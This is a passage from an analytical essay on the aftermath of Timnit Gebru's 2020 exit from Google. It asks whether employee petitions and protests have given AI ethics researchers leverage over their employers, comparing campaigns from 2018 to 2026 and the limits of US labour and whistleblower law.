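On 10 March Google offered Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, up to $60,000 for research on software that detects emotions. He had applied in late November because he admired the Ethical AI team. He turned the money down in solidarity with Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues, as KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money* recounts. Stark said he could afford to decline because his department had enough funding, but many researchers could not. Google said he was the first person to decline one of the more than 6,500 academic grants it had given in 15 years.

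Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept its funding. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, was one of two academics who stayed away from an invitation-only Google event. These refusals cost Google almost no money but mattered more for its reputation among the researchers it wanted to hire and work with.

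In March, Google Walkout for Real Change published another letter, which urged lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protections and conferences to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited. The students' pledge not to work for Google, *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, shows 719 signatures. It is unclear how many of those students would otherwise have taken a job there.

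Dean's approval rating from his staff on diversity and inclusion fell by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%. Bengio resigned on 6 April and later joined Apple. His reasons can only be inferred. He had lost part of his job in the reorganisation, but *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that his farewell email mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell.

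Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face in August 2021 (Tech Brew, *AI ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, 2021). In February 2022, Hanna and Baker explained in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* why they too were leaving the Ethical AI team. Both went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after her exit. In 14 months, the team had lost both its leaders, their manager and at least two other members.

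### What became of the concessions

In February 2025, Google told employees that it would stop setting hiring targets for underrepresented groups, the Wall Street Journal reported. The 2021 pay rule was a separate measure, but executives have less to answer for on diversity without these targets.

The same week, Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed its list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. The petition's organisers had asked Google to support research that furthered those principles. Even if Google had fully agreed, its promise would have depended on a document it could change on its own.

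Publication rules have since become stricter in at least one part of the company. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, the lab that had housed Gebru's team, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. Two years later the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had introduced tougher vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication, according to details quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

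The main motive seems to have been competition with companies such as OpenAI, not fear of critics. But *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, from Sherwood News, reports that researchers also said the lab had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse than rivals'. They said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, so the lab was not simply protecting its own products from criticism. Berkowitz, in *Shifting Tides*, summarises DeepMind's defence that the rules spared researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Researchers had asked for clear rules in 2020, and DeepMind's may well be clearer, but they also give the company more power to delay or stop a paper.

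## Whether petitions give AI researchers leverage over their employers

Researchers who object to what their employer does can leave, or stay and try to change it. A petition is about the easiest way to try, but managers have a reason to give in only if refusing would hurt the company more than agreeing. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes a similar idea from labour economics, that bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing a deal and how well it can withstand the harm to itself. In the paper, published ten months before Gebru's exit, Belfield was fairly hopeful about AI staff because they were scarce and hard to replace, and many worked for companies that needed the public's goodwill.

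### How the petition put pressure on Google

A petition shows managers how many of their staff object, which is hard to see when most unhappy employees keep quiet. The Google employees who signed made up only about 2% of Alphabet's workforce, so the total was not alarming. Pichai had clearly noticed the discontent by the time he apologised to staff, but he could also have learned of it from meetings and internal messages.

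The damage to Google's reputation was probably more important. Dean conceded a "reputational hit", and the fairness conference, Luke Stark and the students who pledged not to work for Google all belonged to the community Google recruits from. The petition added to the damage by giving reporters a rising signature count to print and by collecting well-known names in one place. Still, a prominent Black researcher losing her job over a critical paper would have been news without it, and there is no public evidence that Google struggled to hire afterwards.

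The petition was a weak threat to quit because signing it committed nobody to leaving. Managers did have some reason to fear departures. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. But few people left Google over Gebru's exit, and their departures were spread over more than a year.

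The petition may also have helped draw in legislators, since the nine members of Congress asked for some of the same things in their letter. But the letter did not lead to any law, and they could have learned everything in it from the press. Outside funders had little hold over Google, which pays for its own research. Instead, a few academics put pressure on Google by turning down its money.

### Whether the petition worked

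The argument that the petition gave researchers leverage over Google rests mainly on the order of events. Within twelve weeks of the petition, Google held an inquiry, apologised to staff and announced policy changes, and the Alphabet Workers Union cited Gebru's case at its launch.

Nobody knows what Google would have done without the petition. It coincided with heavy press coverage, the team letter and the letter from Congress. Google's lawyers might have looked into a disputed dismissal anyway, in case Gebru sued, and the company had discussed merging its AI ethics teams before she left. The best evidence that employees made a difference is that Pichai and Dean both said they were sorry that staff had come to doubt their place at Google, so the staff's reaction evidently mattered to them. But the apologies don't show how much of that was due to the petition rather than everything else employees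 said and did that winter. The case for crediting the petition with the diversity measures is especially weak, because none of its demands mentioned them.

Others doubted that appeals to management could work. The day before her exit, Gebru had told colleagues to "stop writing your documents" and pointed them towards Congress. Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, an organiser of the 2018 walkout who had since left Google, wrote about the exit in Wired. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises one of their suggestions, that AI workers should consider unions because their specialised skills are hard to replace. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who has worked with Gebru and Mitchell, has argued for audits of AI systems by third parties independent of the company.

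The outcome mostly supports these critics, since Google never reversed the decision or explained who had wanted the paper stopped. But outsiders without legal powers did no better. The letter from Congress didn't get the decision reversed either. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a survey Raji co-wrote, 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that companies had not carried out. If a company can ignore an auditor as easily as a petition, critics' leverage depends less on whether they work there than on whether anyone can force the company to answer.

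Google's managers defended the company. Dean held that it could set a standard for papers carrying its name, and Kacholia held that a manager could not write to colleagues as Gebru had. Both principles are reasonable, since an employer that pays for research may decline to publish some of it, and most companies would object if a manager told staff to stop working on an official programme. But these principles don't show that Google applied its standard fairly, which is what the petition's organisers disputed.

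The petition's text is also somewhat open to the criticism that its signatories judged too soon, because the organisers called the exit a "retaliatory firing" within a day, before any inquiry. The criticism applies much less to the petition's demands, two of which were for Google to explain itself. More than three quarters of the Google employees who signed did so after the first morning, when they could already read Dean's version in his email to staff. Waiting for the inquiry would not have helped them, because Google never published its findings.

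### Petitions and protests that got results

Google employees had won a dispute with management before. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work in April, Belfield writes, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The letter was only part of the campaign, and several employees also resigned. A study summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* credits workers and the media together, since employees leaked information about Maven and the letter followed the resulting coverage.

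That November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. The walkout helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their complaints out of court.

A much smaller protest in 2018 may be the best example of a threat working. Fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The researchers weren't its employees, but they could withhold collaboration that it wanted, and they said exactly when they would do so. If KAIST had never planned to build weapons, though, it gave up very little by giving that assurance.

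The most forceful staff letter came from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three board members who focused on the safety of highly capable AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The threat gave employees leverage because OpenAI could hardly have operated without them. But they were also siding with a chief executive whom the company's largest investor supported, so their success is weak evidence that researchers who oppose management have similar leverage.

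### The Google petitions of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union launched a petition for protection against layoffs. Quartz (2026) reports that the union tried to deliver it to Pichai early that year and got no substantive response. When members returned on 16 July 2026 with 4,500 signatures, Pichai did not meet them, but they described a productive conversation with one of his staff (*KQED's 4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs*, 2026).

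By then Google had offered voluntary buyouts, one of the union's demands, to more than 70,000 employees. *Googlers for Job Security* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2026) credits the union's campaign and cites Pichai's remark that the company introduced buyouts after listening to employees. The union's timeline makes this less certain, because Google made the first big offer 23 days after the petition's launch, when the last published count was a little over 400 signatures. Buyouts also help a company that wants to shrink. As of April 2026, Google had granted none of the union's demands for guaranteed severance, severance as paid leave and an end to quotas in performance ratings, which would cost it more or limit its control.

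In the union's next petition, in November 2026, more than 500 employees asked Google to let schools turn off the AI features in its search engine, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Google Employees Petition to Let Schools Use Search Without AI*. Google had said that schools could not have Search without those features, just as some large districts were restricting students' use of AI. The employees warned that schools might abandon Google's products altogether, which would put jobs at risk. The warning was believable because New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were already considering other search engines. On 1 December, however, Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, still described the choice as Search with AI or no Search. If Google changes its mind, the districts will probably deserve more of the credit than the petition.

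### Letters on military use and safety

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 signatures. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at nearly a thousand. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean asking for the same limits.

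Dean, whose decision the 2020 petition had attacked, sided with employees this time, joining more than 30 Google and OpenAI staff in a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). Google nevertheless agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the deal, but Google told staff it "proudly" worked with the military (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

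The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products, so Google could expect similar treatment if it did what its employees asked. OpenAI also signed a deal with the Pentagon, but customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's employees had not managed to impose similar losses on their company.

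Other staff have appealed to governments instead. In July 2026 about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government for regulation (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). They wanted help slowing the industry down (Euronews, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down*, 2026). By early December Congress had passed no such law. A researcher named Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, may have had more influence on Congress than the petition did. Coxon's public letter about leaving drew more than 100 million views and brought three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

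The table compares the main campaigns. The 2018 percentages are based on Alphabet's reported workforce of about 85,000 in March and 94,000 in September, and the 2026 percentages are based on KQED's figure of more than 190,000.

| Campaign | Number and share of staff | Threat or action | Demand | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000 (3.5%) | Several resignations | Leave the project | Google did not renew the contract | Belfield |
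| Walkout, 2018 | 20,000 (about 21%, counting contractors) | One-day stoppage | Change how Google handles misconduct | Forced arbitration ended for full-time staff | Belfield |
| The petition, 2020 | 2,695 (2.0%) | None | Explain the decision; protect research | Partly met | No Tech For Tyrants |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 700 (over 90%) | Move to Microsoft | Reinstate Altman; board resigns | Altman returned; three members left | Fortune |
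| Layoffs, 2025–26 | 4,500 (2.4%) | None reported | Buyouts and severance rights | Buyouts offered; other demands unmet in April 2026 | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 1,000 (0.5%) | None reported | Reject the deal | Google kept it | Nolan |
| Search in schools, 2026 | Over 500 (0.3%) | Warning of lost business | Let schools turn off AI | No change by 1 December | Merod |

The share of staff who sign a petition explains rather little about whether it succeeds. Not many more of Google's employees signed the Maven letter than signed the 2020 petition, yet the Maven letter succeeded. Its signatories wanted Google to drop one contract, which the company could do by letting it expire. Senior executives could have fully satisfied Gebru's supporters only by admitting that they had treated her wrongly. Resignations and work stoppages also seem to help, but seven cases are too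 few to prove it, particularly since employees may resign or stop work mostly in disputes they already expect to win.

### Why ethics researchers have less power than other AI staff

Belfield's optimism was based on a review of six years of activism. It depended on demand for AI workers staying ahead of supply and on the workers staying united, both of which could change. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune in 2026 that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies thought AI might replace engineers. She added that Google had learned from Maven to close many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

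Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their study and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Many people declined to be interviewed, often because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may miss those with the most to hide or fear. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

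The interviewees described colleagues who liked the idea of ethics but had no time for it before a product launch. Product managers controlled budgets and schedules, while ethics staff usually had no authority to delay anything. Ethics staff relied on persuasion and personal contacts, but frequent reorganisations broke up those contacts. One intern had three bosses in three months. A former ethics worker, whom the study calls Dave, left his job because he expected that he would be the one who had to blow the whistle, without protection. Many participants mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk to people from marginalised backgrounds.

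This makes Belfield's argument harder to apply to Gebru's team. A company has an urgent problem if the engineers who run its search engine stop work, but it can still launch products, perhaps sooner, if its ethics researchers stop. The Ethical AI team could embarrass Google by refusing to work, but could not disrupt its business. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern in which employees speak out and the company then dissolves their team in a reorganisation, and it counts the aftermath of Gebru's firing as a version of this.

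Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan argue in their chapter *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* that workers can claim a say over AI because they are subject to it, make it, or know the systems closely. Gebru's team had an especially good claim to that knowledge, but being right about a system does not give researchers power over it.

### What the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union, so Google could not lawfully fire ordinary employees for jointly protesting its treatment of staff. The Act less clearly covers protests about what a company sells or publishes, and the petition made both kinds of complaint.

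The Act excludes supervisors, defined by their duties rather than their titles. A person who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, or to effectively recommend such decisions, generally counts as one. Gebru and Mitchell led a team, and Kacholia cited the standards expected of "a Google manager" when she ended Gebru's employment. Gebru and Mitchell, who took the greatest risks, therefore probably had less protection under the Act than the employees who signed in their support. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately protects managers from retaliation for opposing race or sex discrimination, but they must show that their complaint was the reason for the punishment.

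Whistleblower law has a different gap. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks publicly after other routes had failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), explain that the signatories felt exposed because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers they feared weren't illegal. Federal proposals to fill the gap were still pending in August 2026.

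California has gone further with an AI safety law that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed coverage to staff who work on serious safety incidents, as critics describe in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A researcher in Gebru's position would gain little from the law because biased training data and energy use fall well short of that threshold.

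Even with a good law, it could be hard to prove why a researcher was fired. Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on its investigation of a security incident involving Hugging Face. The company said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its phrase "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside auditor he was assigned to deal with. OpenAI did not disclose its specific reasons, and its statement did not link the firings to METR or the incident.

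In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni insist that they acted within the company's norms and warn that colleagues are now afraid to speak. The dispute closely resembles Mitchell's. Safety and ethics staff handle confidential material and often talk to outsiders, so an employer can nearly always find a rule to cite, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is the real reason.

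### A union or independent research

A union can keep a campaign going, though it cannot remove these limits. Google Walkout for Real Change gathered most of its signatures in a week. The Alphabet Workers Union spent 18 months on its layoffs petition, adding demonstrations and mass emails, and collected more signatures from Google staff. The union has still had to rely on persuading Google. If a majority of workers in a bargaining unit chose a union, the company would be legally required to negotiate with it over pay and conditions, though not over every research or product decision. Supervisors would have no right to join that unit, so it would probably exclude team leaders such as Gebru.

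On 2 December 2021, a year after her exit from Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. She has since become more sceptical of reform from within, and told the Guardian in 2023 that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure.

No Google vice president can order DAIR's researchers to withdraw a paper, but the researchers depend on foundations, which have their own priorities and much less money than Google. They have also given up the access that let a member of the Ethical AI team get Smart Reply changed by talking to an engineer.
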